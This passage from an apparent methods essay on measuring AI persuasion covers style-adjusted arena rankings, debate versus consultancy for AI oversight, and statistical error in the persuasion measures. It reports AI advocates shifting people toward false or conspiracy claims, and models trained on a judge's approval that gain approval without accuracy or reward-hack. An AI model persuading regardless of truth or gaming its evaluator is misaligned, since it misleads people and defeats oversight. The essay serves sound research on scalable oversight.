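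Telling the model to use only accurate arguments helped considerably. Average accuracy rose to 89.9 for arguments against the theories and 85.6 for arguments in favour. The shift towards the theories fell to 4.6 points, while the shift away from them stayed at 11.0. S was then 7.8 and D 3.2, which lowers the uninformative share from 0.96 to 0.71. The model still moved people towards falsehoods when it argued for the theories, using claims almost as accurate as those against them. The plainly false claims that remained, about 6% of the total, may have caused some of this, and selective use of true claims may have caused the rest.

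Fact-checking may still catch more deception than this suggests. In the track-record experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 51% of the models' conversations contained false statements and 37% contained statements that were true but misleading. Only 1.4% of all conversations, including those with human advisors, contained misleading statements but no false ones. But raters agreed less about what counted as misleading than about anything else they coded, so they may have missed some misleading statements.

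### Adjusting for length and style

Model rankings often come from "arenas", websites where users see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. Users tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting, though length and formatting may have little to do with quality. Many rankings therefore use a regression to remove the influence of style.

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β and predicts votes from the difference:

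P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

To adjust for style, the analyst measures how much the two answers in each vote differ in length, bold text, lists and so on, and adds those differences to the formula:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …)

Each Δ is a difference in one feature, measured in standard deviations, and each γ is the weight that voters appear to give it. A computer finds the strengths and weights that together best predict the votes. The style weights come largely from comparing votes on the same models, whose answers vary in style from question to question. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths, so it estimates which model would win if both answers had the same style.

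*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) used a similar regression to correct for an LLM judge's bias toward long answers. The correlation between its ranking and one based on human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the human voters may have favored long answers too. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), Arena.ai's leaderboard has adjusted for style by default since May 2025.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models in Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after allowing for the models and other formatting. If a model wins 55% of its votes against another and always uses that much more bold text, adjusting for the bold text reduces its expected share to 50.7%. When the regression included formatting, Mistral Large fell from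 3rd place to 24th and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. With length, vocabulary and sentence structure also included, 36 models moved at least ten places from their unadjusted ranks.

The adjusted rankings were no better at predicting ability. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven capability benchmarks that Zilinskas and colleagues checked. For the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.70 with the formatting adjustment and to 0.64 with the full adjustment. The samples were small (10 to 38 models per benchmark), and none of the changes from the formatting adjustment was clearly different from zero. But if the effect of style were mostly bias, we would expect removing it to raise the correlations.

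An invented example shows how the adjustment can hide a real difference in quality. Two models answer questions about home repairs, and a good answer includes a safety warning that adds 50 words. Model X gives the warning in 80% of its answers and model Y in 40%, and the models are otherwise identical. When only one answer has the warning, that answer gets 90% of the votes. Otherwise the votes split evenly. X therefore wins 66% of the time. But an answer is longer exactly when it alone has the warning, so the regression can attribute X's whole advantage to length and rate the models as equal.

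If the warning were instead 50 words of padding that voters happen to like, every number would stay the same, but the adjustment would now be correct. No analysis of these votes could distinguish the two cases. To do that, an experimenter would have to change the length while keeping the substance fixed, as control messages do.

There are hints of both situations in the French votes. Code blocks improved an answer's chances on programming questions and hurt them on writing tasks, as one would expect if users valued formatting where it was useful, but bold text helped in nearly every kind of task. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. A large gap between them shows that a model's position depends on style, but it doesn't show whether the model deserves that position.

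### Borrowing from questions with known answers

An experimenter can also estimate D for open questions by measuring it on questions with known answers. The known questions should resemble the open ones in subject, format, difficulty and how sure judges are before they hear the advocate. The same advocate argues both sides of the questions in both sets to the same judges, who shouldn't be able to tell the sets apart. The experimenter then calculates S and D on the known questions and S on the open ones. If the two values of S match, the experimenter may use D from the known questions as an estimate for the open ones. If they differ widely, judges are responding differently to the two sets, and the estimate is unsafe to use.

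This assumes judges respond to true and false arguments the same way on both sets. Matching values of S support the assumption but can't prove it, because the average rise can be equal even when the split between true and false answers differs.

Differences in difficulty between the known and open questions are a particular danger. In the track-record experiments, arguing for the truth gave models an advantage of about 17 points against people who were 90% confident, but only 1 point against people who were 50% confident. Suppose judges are confident on 80% of the known questions but only 20% of the open ones. The average advantage would be 13.8 points on the known questions and 4.2 on the open ones, so applying the first figure to the open questions would overstate the advantage about threefold. Reweighting the known questions to match the open ones corrects this, but only for differences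 that the experimenter has measured. Questions usually lack an agreed answer because they are hard, so this error will tend to make persuasion look more informative than it is.

The same approach can estimate how many of an advocate's answers are right. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) examines a standard correction that, in the notation used here, is

share of answers that are true = (p − F) / (H − F),

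where p is the share of answers the judge accepts on the open questions, and H and F come from the known ones. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, H was 82.4% and F was 44.9% after people talked to Claude. If people accepted 70% of Claude's answers to some open questions, the formula would put the share of true ones at 67%. But if those questions were harder and F was really 55%, the share would be only 55%. Asking an LLM judge several times and taking the majority verdict isn't a dependable remedy, because it makes the judge wrong even more often on any case it usually gets wrong.

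These errors can outweigh the benefit of correction. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) measured LLM judges' error rates on one AI agent's work and used them to correct the judges' verdicts on another agent's work. The correction raised the average error in comparing agents from 4.3 to 6.7 points and made 58% of the comparisons less accurate.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Two sets of questions can match in everything the experimenter observes, including the judge's reports, and still differ in which answers are true, so no method that lacks answers from the new set can work for both.

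But a few answers from the new set help a great deal. Afrin and Shihab compared ways of correcting the probabilities stated by 13 LLM judges across eight kinds of task. A correction fitted to another task made them worse in 34% of cases, while a simpler one fitted to 16 answers from the task itself made them worse in 9%. An experimenter who plans to transfer a result should therefore try to settle at least a small random sample of the open questions, for example by waiting for some forecasts to resolve or paying experts to investigate some disputed claims in depth. The sample has to be random because judges are probably hardest to mislead on the questions that are easiest to settle.

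## Whether an opposing advocate makes persuasion more informative

Evaluators can also use S and D to compare ways of advising a judge on questions with known answers. Debate is the most studied alternative to a lone advocate. Researchers proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, hoping that a lie would be easier to refute than to tell convincingly. If so, adding an opponent should reduce uninformative persuasion and increase informative persuasion.

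### What cancels when both sides argue

On the plausibility scale of signal detection theory, true answers score d' higher than false ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. An advocate adds a push, b, to whichever answer it supports. A lone advocate pushes only the assigned answer, so the judge accepts it more often whether or not it is true. Two equally skilled advocates push both answers, and the judge picks the true one if

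(true score + b) − (false score + b) > 0.

The push drops out. The difference between the two scores averages d' and has a standard deviation of √2, so the judge's accuracy is

Φ(d'/√2),

where Φ turns a distance in standard deviations back into a share, the reverse of z. Here d' includes any advantage the true side has because its case is more convincing. If the false side usually has the more convincing case, d' can be negative, and the debate will leave the judge worse than a coin flip.

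The advocates' pushes cancel only if they are equally strong. A judge with a d' of 0.94 should be right 75% of the time after hearing two equal advocates. If one advocate pushes harder by one standard deviation, the judge is right 91% of the time when that advocate has the true side and 48% when it has the false side. Even with sides assigned at random, the judge's average accuracy falls to 70%. A push that varies from one message to the next also doesn't cancel, and the noise it adds to the comparison can hurt a judge who already knew the answer.

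In a debate, a judge who must choose between two answers accepts one and rejects the other, so S is always zero, however forceful the advocates are. U is then zero whenever accuracy changes, even if the change is tiny or for the worse. Comparing U between debate and consultancy would therefore make debate look perfect by definition. D is the figure to compare, because in both cases it measures how much the judge's accuracy changes from working alone.

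### Why beating consultancy is a weak test

Early results looked very good for debate. In Khan and colleagues' hidden-story experiment, human judges were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy, while LLM judges were right 76% of the time in debate and 54% in consultancy. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate outperformed consultancy on all nine of their tasks. But they warned that consultancy is probably easy to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

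A judge who mostly agrees with the consultant can't do well under those rules. A judge who accepts 90% of assigned answers can be right at most 60% of the time, by accepting every true answer and 80% of the false ones. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that Khan and colleagues' LLM judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Combining 90% agreement with the 54% accuracy and the 48% that LLM judges scored alone gives an S of about 40 points, a D of 6 and a U of 0.87. These figures may not all come from the same sessions, so the split is rough. Still, almost any format that stopped the judge from agreeing so readily would have produced higher accuracy than this consultancy.

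For the human judges, who scored 60% alone, D was 18 points in consultancy and 28 in debate. The overall accuracies aren't enough to calculate S for consultancy, but Khan and colleagues attribute the human judges' lower accuracy there to consultants who argued for wrong answers.

Arnesen and colleagues investigated which part of a debate helps. They used 433 hidden-story questions of the same kind, with a small language model, Llama 3 8B, as the advocate. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, initially agreed with consultants 72% of the time, an S of 22 points, so they retrained it on human judgments from earlier experiments until its probabilities were better calibrated. They then compared four formats.

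| Format | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | The case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each case in a separate session, with the two results averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases, with a second speech that can reply to the opponent | 77% |

Double consultancy closes seven points of the nine-point gap in judge accuracy between single consultancy and debate, although neither advocate has read the other's case. It is unclear whether the other two points come from rebuttal, since judges were just as accurate after single-round debates, in which neither debater could reply. Arnesen and colleagues think the remaining difference may be because the debaters had trained against opponents while the consultants had trained alone.

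The formula above predicts much the same. A judge who is right 68% of the time with one advocate, and doesn't lean towards acceptance or rejection, has a d' of 0.94. Seeing an argument for each answer should raise accuracy to 75%, as double consultancy did. For Khan and colleagues' human judges, the formula predicts a rise from 78% to 86%, or slightly more if they leaned towards the consultant. Their actual accuracy in debate was 88%. The formula also gives the 84% that Michael and colleagues found with human debaters, but it predicts 89% for their GPT-4 debates, where judges reached only 78%. This gap is probably in part because GPT-4 had lied so poorly as a lone consultant.

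The calculation treats the two arguments as independent evidence, which is only roughly true. But it suggests that much of debate's lead over consultancy would appear even if the advocates ignored each other. The judge benefits from getting more evidence and less one-sided pressure, but this doesn't show that lies are easy to refute.

When Khan and colleagues asked an LLM judge for several verdicts and took the majority, accuracy rose by 4 points in debate but fell by up to half a point in consultancy. Voting averages out random errors but doesn't correct a general tendency to side with the consultant.

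### Whether judges do better than they would alone

A harder test is whether debate beats having no advocate at all. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used Gemini 1.5 Pro for the advocates and four models as judges, with 128 questions for each task. When the advocates could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, debate beat unaided answering for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. All the judges did better when they read the text themselves than when they relied on debate.

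When the judge had the same material as the advocates, the benefit mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change. Gemma 7B did worse with debate than alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged debates between copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had little to learn from debaters no more able than itself. They also suspect that ordinary training prepares models better for answering questions directly than for judging debates.

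Later work also suggests that debate helps when the judge's ability is in a middle range. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) found that debate improved on its baselines when the weak judge was above a certain level of ability. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), that study found a benefit only when the debaters were better than the judge at classifying answers.

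That paper's results for LLM judges were mixed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the safety of "mirror life", and the judges answered before and after reading the arguments.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
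| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew most of the answers, so an argument for the true answer could do little to raise their accuracy, while an argument for the false answer could still lower it. Consultancy was no better for Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

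### Judges who already hold an opinion

Most people don't come to a question with an open mind, particularly on controversial subjects. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o argued to them about the truth of specific claims, with access to reference sources, in 448 consultancies and 448 debates. (The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with LLM judges.)

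The paper breaks the consultancies down by whether the consultant was right and whether it agreed with the judge's first answer, and these counts give the rates needed to calculate S.

| Judges in consultancy | Accepts true answers | Accepts false answers | S | D | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.9% → 83.9% | 39.1% → 62.6% | 22.7 | −0.7 | 0.97 |
| Mainstream | 63.0% → 86.1% | 36.1% → 71.4% | 29.2 | −6.1 | 0.83 |
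| Sceptical | 60.9% → 81.8% | 42.3% → 53.2% | 15.9 | +5.0 | 0.76 |

The consultant was very persuasive, and nearly all of its effect was uninformative. D differs slightly from the change in accuracy because the consultant argued for the true answer in 218 sessions and the false one in 230. The near-zero D for the whole group may be the average of opposite effects, with the consultant misleading mainstream judges and helping sceptics, but each group's D could easily be off by 7 points, so neither is clearly different from zero.

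The consultant was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer. When it disagreed with a judge who was wrong, it changed the judge's mind 75% of the time, compared with 51% when the judge was right. But more judges started out right than wrong, so the consultant had more right answers to argue against. It talked judges out of 71 right answers and corrected 62 wrong ones. A consultant can therefore be more persuasive when it is right and still leave judges no more accurate overall.

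Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, a D of 6.9 points, and the gain was almost the same for mainstream and sceptical judges. Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. The improvement is again about what two separate arguments should produce. The consultancy judges' final acceptance rates give a d' of 0.67, which predicts 68% accuracy with both sides present. That prediction may be too high, because these judges relied partly on what they already knew, and a second argument doesn't double that knowledge.

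*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a larger effect for people. The experiment had 507 participants across five conditions, balanced so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

The contrast is less decisive because the debate group began below chance. If the debate had only made people doubt their first answers and guess, their accuracy would still have risen from 41% to 50%. The groups' final accuracies differ by 9 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points, because the percentages imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people.

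Results from two other groups strengthen the case for debate. Both groups read a debate and answered again before discussing it with other people or with AI models. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Neither rise is significant on its own after correction for multiple tests, but when all three groups are pooled, accuracy rose from about 48%, which is close to chance, to about 59%. Debate therefore probably helped, by perhaps 10 points rather than 16.

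The same experiment shows how a lone advocate affects a judge with fixed views. The researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. Consultancy moved accuracy towards 50% in both cases, from 92% to 75% for judges with the true belief and from 11% to 21% for judges with the false one. Assuming that arguing for an answer never made these judges less likely to accept it, S was between 17 and 25 points for the first group and between 10 and 21 for the second.

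Debate removed that pull, but the judges then relied on the beliefs they had been given. Accuracy went from 91% to 93% when judges had been given the true belief, and from 13% to 8% when they had been given the false one. When the opposing arguments cancel out and neither is convincing enough, the judge's initial belief decides the verdict.

### Showing both cases before a conversation

Someone who has already seen an AI's answer may look mainly for reasons to believe it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hearing both sides first would help. Its 192 participants each answered four two-option questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They could question GPT-3.5 as much as they liked, and they knew that it was usually but not always right. When asked directly, it answered three of the four questions correctly. Half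 the participants first read arguments from the model for both answers.

Reading both arguments made people follow the model less. On average, the odds they gave its answer about tripled during the task, compared with a fivefold increase for people who hadn't read the arguments. They were also more accurate on questions the model got wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 75%.

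Reading the two arguments therefore seems to have made people move less towards the model's answer, rather than made them better at telling when it was right. Both groups moved further towards the model's answer when it was right than when it was wrong, but reading the two arguments didn't detectably widen that difference. It also made people's final probabilities slightly worse on the Brier score. When an AI is right three-quarters of the time, following it less helps only if people can tell which answers to doubt.

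The difference between right and wrong answers partly reflects inconsistency in the model's own answers. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant ended up right even though the model's recorded answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had supported the correct answer during the conversation. Experimenters measuring persuasion need to record what the advocate argued in each session, since the model may give a different answer in a separate test.

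### When training rewards the judge's approval

An advocate can be instructed to be persuasive, but training can make it better at persuading. The model Wen and colleagues studied learned to win approval without becoming more correct. Adding an opponent that is also trying to win might prevent this, because the advocate would then have to make the better case.

Khan and colleagues approximated training by having a model write many arguments and keeping the one that a second model rated most persuasive. Judges became less accurate as this made consultants more successful, but more accurate as it made debaters more successful. Their explanation is that public models already argue well for the truth, so selecting for persuasion mostly improves their arguments for false answers. An opponent can expose flaws in some of these arguments, but a consultant has no opponent.

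Part of the difference between consultancy and debate is arithmetic. A consultant who wins every time leaves the judge at 50% accuracy, while a debater facing a copy of itself wins half the time, however skilled it becomes.

Arnesen and colleagues then trained their advocates on the judge's confidence, without using an answer key. The judge's approval of consultants rose from 36% to 50%, but its accuracy didn't improve. S rose by 14 points while D stayed about the same, so essentially all the extra persuasion was uninformative. The final approval rate wasn't excessive, since half the assigned answers were true. Training made the judge less suspicious of consultants, but no better at telling when suspicion was justified.

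The debaters improved too. Their win rate against other versions of the model rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 points more accurate. The debaters also learned to quote almost twice as much from the story. Their skills also worked on other judges. Across stages of training, debaters' success with the original judge correlated at 0.98 with their success with an untrained GPT-4o judge. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that much of what they had learned was specific to the original judge.

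*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test in which the model also chose its own answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an LLM judge's verdicts provide the reward. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved difficult mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, voted eight times on whether each answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic, arguing against each solution and earning the share of unfavourable votes. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

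Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising after accuracy had peaked and begun to fall, and its verdicts became less reliable. Adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak, because developers who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

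This debate is less balanced than one in which each advocate defends an answer. The judge accepts or rejects a single solution, and the critic always argues for rejection, so S is no longer zero by definition. An overly persuasive critic will make the judge reject right and wrong solutions alike. In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, the critic soon won almost every time. The researchers restored the balance by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the experiment, and they think critics would mislead the judge by default without some such restriction. However, a subtle error may take more words to explain than the limit allows.

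The critic's instructions made little difference once training began. One critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws, but its reward still depended on getting solutions rejected. It became just as adversarial as a critic instructed to make the strongest case against the solution.

Letting the solver reply to the critique helped when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts were then most reliable with a critique and a rebuttal, less reliable with a critique alone, and least reliable with neither. The solver was almost as accurate with the weakened judge and a rebuttal as with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

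Approval and accuracy can't provide S and D here, because training changed the answers as well as the arguments. To separate these effects, an experimenter could take the model at several stages of training and have it argue for the same fixed set of right and wrong answers. A related test in the paper suggests that the judge was part of the problem. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when the researchers trained it to do so using the correct answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict.

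Wells and colleagues also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics in 2026, but found that the judge was less protected from being misled. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with unfounded criticism. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in that experiment had almost mastered its easier problems before training, and they think the researchers restricted its reasoning to weaken it for that reason. The two experiments also used different models, so the reason for the disagreement remains uncertain. A misled judge may be tolerable to a developer who only wants better solutions, as long as the solver keeps improving, but not to an evaluator who relies on the judge's verdicts.

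## Sampling error, choice of scale and what to report

All the values of S and D given so far are estimates from a limited number of judges and questions, and D is usually less certain than S. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, Claude's S was 13.65 points and its D was −1.45. Judging whether that D reflects a small loss, a small gain or no change requires its standard error. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the result of an infinitely large experiment.

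### Why D is less precise than S

On two-option questions, let T be judges' accuracy when the advocate argues for the truth, A their accuracy when it argues for the wrong answer, and B the accuracy of people working alone. The definitions of S and D then simplify to

S = (T − A) / 2

D = (T + A) / 2 − B

The baseline B cancels out of S, so errors in measuring it don't affect S at all. They carry over in full to D.

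The standard error of an average is the standard deviation between people divided by the square root of the number of people. The published standard deviations are 20.3 for T and 31.2 for A, with 354 people each, and 18.1 for B, with 180 people. The three standard errors are therefore 1.08, 1.66 and 1.35 points, and

SE(S) = ½ √(1.08² + 1.66²) = 0.99

SE(D) = √(0.99² + 1.35²) = 1.67

The 95% confidence intervals, which extend about two standard errors either side of the estimates, run from 11.7 to 15.6 for S and from −4.7 to +1.8 for D. Claude clearly made people more likely to agree, but it may have lowered their accuracy by nearly 5 points or raised it by nearly 2.

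These formulas treat T and A as independent, although the same people supplied both, and someone who agrees readily will score high on T and low on A. S also equals overall agreement minus 50 points, so the standard deviation of overall agreement (20.2) provides a check. It gives a standard error of 1.07 for S, and the corresponding figure for D is 1.62, so assuming independence has little effect here.

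The choice of questions matters more. Leaving out the 12 easiest of the quiz's 54 questions, for example, moves Claude's D by more than two standard errors. The calculation treats the 54 questions as fixed, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating questions as a sample from a larger pool, because evaluators want to know about the skill rather than those particular questions.

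### How many judges it takes to detect a small D

By the usual convention, an experiment should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of detecting one that doesn't exist. Miller shows that the smallest effect an experiment can detect by this standard is 2.8 standard errors. For D in the quiz, that is 4.7 points, so the experiment would probably have missed a D of 2.

To detect a D of 2 points, with as many people working alone as with the advocate, each group needs

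n = 2.8² × (346 + 328) / 2² ≈ 1,320 people.

Here 346 is the variance between people in (T + A)/2, and 328 is the variance in B. The total is about 2,640 people, roughly five times the 534 in the Claude comparison. Detecting an S of 2 points would take only 700 to 800 people, and none of them would need to work alone.

The study would need fewer judges if each one answered every question both before and after hearing the advocate. D would then be the average change in accuracy. If the two scores had a correlation of 0.5, about 660 judges would be enough, though the first answer might influence the second.

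### When U means very little

If an advocate has no effect, U is undefined. Sampling error will still make the estimates of S and D differ from zero, so the formula will produce a number. With the standard errors from the quiz, 95% of repeated experiments would give an estimate of U between 0.02 and 0.94, with a median of 0.37. A researcher could report that 37% of the persuasion was uninformative when there had been no persuasion.

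This is a general problem with ratios. *Ratios* (2007) explains that if the confidence interval of the denominator includes zero, the interval for the ratio is unbounded, because dividing by a number close to zero can give a result of any size. It also warns that intervals from methods that always produce finite limits can miss the true ratio far more often than they should. U can't exceed 1, so its interval instead reaches 1 or covers almost the whole range.

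For Claude, the interval for D includes zero, so the interval for U extends to 1. The lower end for U is about 13.65 / (13.65 + 4.7), or 0.74. The human persuaders have a U of exactly 1.00, but their D of zero has a margin of 3.3 points, so their U could be as low as 0.70.

Sampling error also biases U downwards when the true D is zero, because an error in either direction increases D's absolute value. If Claude's effect had been purely uninformative, an experiment of this size would typically have given a U of about 0.92. The observed 0.90 is therefore no evidence that a tenth of the effect depended on the truth.

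Researchers should report S and D with their intervals next to any U, and leave U out when both intervals include zero.

### When percentage points and d' disagree

A simple shift in a judge's threshold looks partly misleading when measured in percentage points. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of true answers and 50% of false ones, and an advocate lowers the judge's threshold by half a standard deviation without changing how plausible any answer seems. Acceptance rises to only 96% for true answers but to 69% for false ones. D is therefore −6.4 points, although d' stays the same by construction.

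The plain explanations that Cai and colleagues tested gave a D of −1.0 points but an average change in d' of +0.04. The two measures diverge more for some individual judges. When Qwen3-VL-8B read reasoning traces, the share of right answers it accepted rose from 79.3% to 97.6%, and the share of wrong answers from 59.4% to 87.5%. D was −4.9 points, but d' rose from 0.58 to 0.83.

Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. On an even mix of answers, the judge's accuracy fell from 60% to 55%, which matters to someone using its verdicts as they are. The higher d' suggests that with a neutral threshold, accuracy could have risen from 61% to 66%, so someone able to adjust the threshold might prefer to keep the traces.

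However, the gain in d' depends on very few answers. The judge accepted 97.6% of the 84 right answers, rejecting 2. If it had rejected 4, d' would have fallen slightly instead of rising. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) recommends questions on which accuracy is between 70% and 85%, where estimates of d' are most precise. When rates are close to 0% or 100%, a report should give the underlying counts and both versions of the result.

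Neither scale reflects how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the restaurant audits by Chen and colleagues, for every 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, a detailed account of checking eliminated about 7 missed errors but added about 105 wrongful rejections. The account was worth including only if a missed error did at least 15 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection.

### Testing the two bell curves

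Calculating d' assumes that true answers vary in plausibility as much as false ones. If true answers vary more, d' changes whenever the threshold moves. Suppose the false answers have a standard deviation of 1 and the true answers have one of 1.67. At one threshold, a judge might accept 69% of true answers and 30% of false ones, which gives a d' of 1.01. At a lower threshold, with the same distributions, the judge accepts 83% and 60%, and d' is 0.70. U would be 0.80, even though the advocate only lowered the threshold.

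Confidence ratings let an experimenter check the assumption. Cai and colleagues' judges could give four verdicts, so an experimenter can count only "definitely correct" as acceptance, or the two most favourable verdicts, or all but "definitely incorrect", and calculate H and F each time. Plotting the three pairs gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how H and F change together as the threshold moves.

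If the true and false answers each follow a bell curve, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line whose slope is the spread of the false answers divided by the spread of the true ones. A slope of 1 means the spreads are equal, so d' is about the same at every confidence level. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* checked whether d' was constant for individual listeners and found that it was for some but clearly not for others.

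Language models may also violate the equal-variance assumption. Cacioli had three small models answer factual questions and used the probability each gave its own answer as a confidence rating. The z-ROC slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions and as low as 0.52, compared with about 0.8 in studies of human memory. These models were answering questions rather than judging an advocate's claims, so LLM judges may have different slopes, but the results are a good reason to measure them.

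When the slope s differs from 1, a measure called dₐ can replace d'. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)].

In the example with unequal curves, s is 0.6 and dₐ is 0.97 at both thresholds, so it correctly shows no change.

Comparing whole curves is better still. If the points with and without the advocate lie on the same curve, only the judge's threshold has moved. If the advocate's points lie on a higher curve, the judge has got better at telling true answers from false ones.

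A similar comparison overturned a long-standing finding about reasoning. People accept an argument more readily, valid or not, when they find its conclusion believable. Researchers comparing raw acceptance rates had concluded that believability also affected how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes how Dube and colleagues collected confidence ratings and found that the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell on the same curve, which meant that the apparent change in ability had come from the scale.

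The same error can occur with any measure based on a single pair of rates. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* points out that each such measure implies its own ROC curve. D implies a straight line along which H − F is constant, and d' implies a symmetrical curve. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* warns that if the implied curve is wrong, two conditions that differ only in bias can appear to differ in sensitivity. D still correctly measures the change in accuracy, but it can't prove that the judge's ability changed.

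The area under the ROC curve (AUC) doesn't depend on assumptions about the curve's shape. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. In Cacioli's study, estimates of dₐ for one model changed by an average of 0.45 depending on how he grouped the confidence levels, while the model's AUC was stable.

Graded ratings can also reveal an ability that yes-or-no verdicts miss. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes a pilot in which four models judged whether people or AI had written German chat messages. Claude Opus 4.6 called at most 16% of the AI messages AI-written, yet its confidence ratings gave an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90. For models whose internal probabilities are available, Laubrock used the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers as the rating, averaged over both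 orders of the options.

An ROC curve needs a fair amount of data. *Multisensory processing impacts memory for objects and their sources* cites a guideline of at least 50 items of each kind per condition. Its researchers had only 45, so they dropped a planned ROC analysis. Cai and colleagues' 84 right and 96 wrong answers are enough to plot a curve for each judge. The quiz takers answered only ten questions each, so a curve would have to pool answers from people who may use the confidence scale differently.

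### Averages that hide opposite effects

An average D near zero can mean that the advocate helped no one, or that it helped some judges and misled others. A large spread between judges may indicate the second, but some spread will arise by chance when each judge answers only a few questions.

In the quiz, each person heard Claude argue for about five wrong answers. If everyone had been equally likely to accept them, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 23 points in acceptance rates between people. The actual standard deviation was 32, so people did differ in how well they resisted false arguments. For true answers, chance alone would have produced 15 points and the actual figure was 16, so any real differences between people were small.

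By the same check, Cai and colleagues' judges may not have differed in whether plain explanations helped them. The change in d' ranged from −0.28 for Gemini 3 Flash to +0.50 for GPT-5.6 Luna, with a standard deviation of 0.22, and by a rough calculation sampling error alone would produce a spread of 0.2 to 0.3. The judges clearly differed in how far their thresholds moved, where the standard deviation was 0.36 and sampling error explains at most about 0.15.

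Researchers should therefore compare the spread with what chance would produce before claiming that an advocate helps some judges and misleads others. If they expect particular groups to respond differently, they should name those groups in advance and report S and D for each.

### Repeated verdicts that look like extra data

An LLM judge can produce thousands of verdicts from a few dozen questions, and treating them all as independent makes the confidence intervals far too narrow. Cai and colleagues wrote 82 persuasive texts for each question, so a single judge gave 7,872 verdicts on 96 wrong answers. If those verdicts were independent, an acceptance rate of 70% would have a standard error of 0.5 points. If the judge always gave the same verdict on the same answer, the standard error would be 4.7 points. The actual standard error is somewhere between the two, and Cai and colleagues allowed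 for the dependence between verdicts by resampling whole questions when they calculated their intervals.

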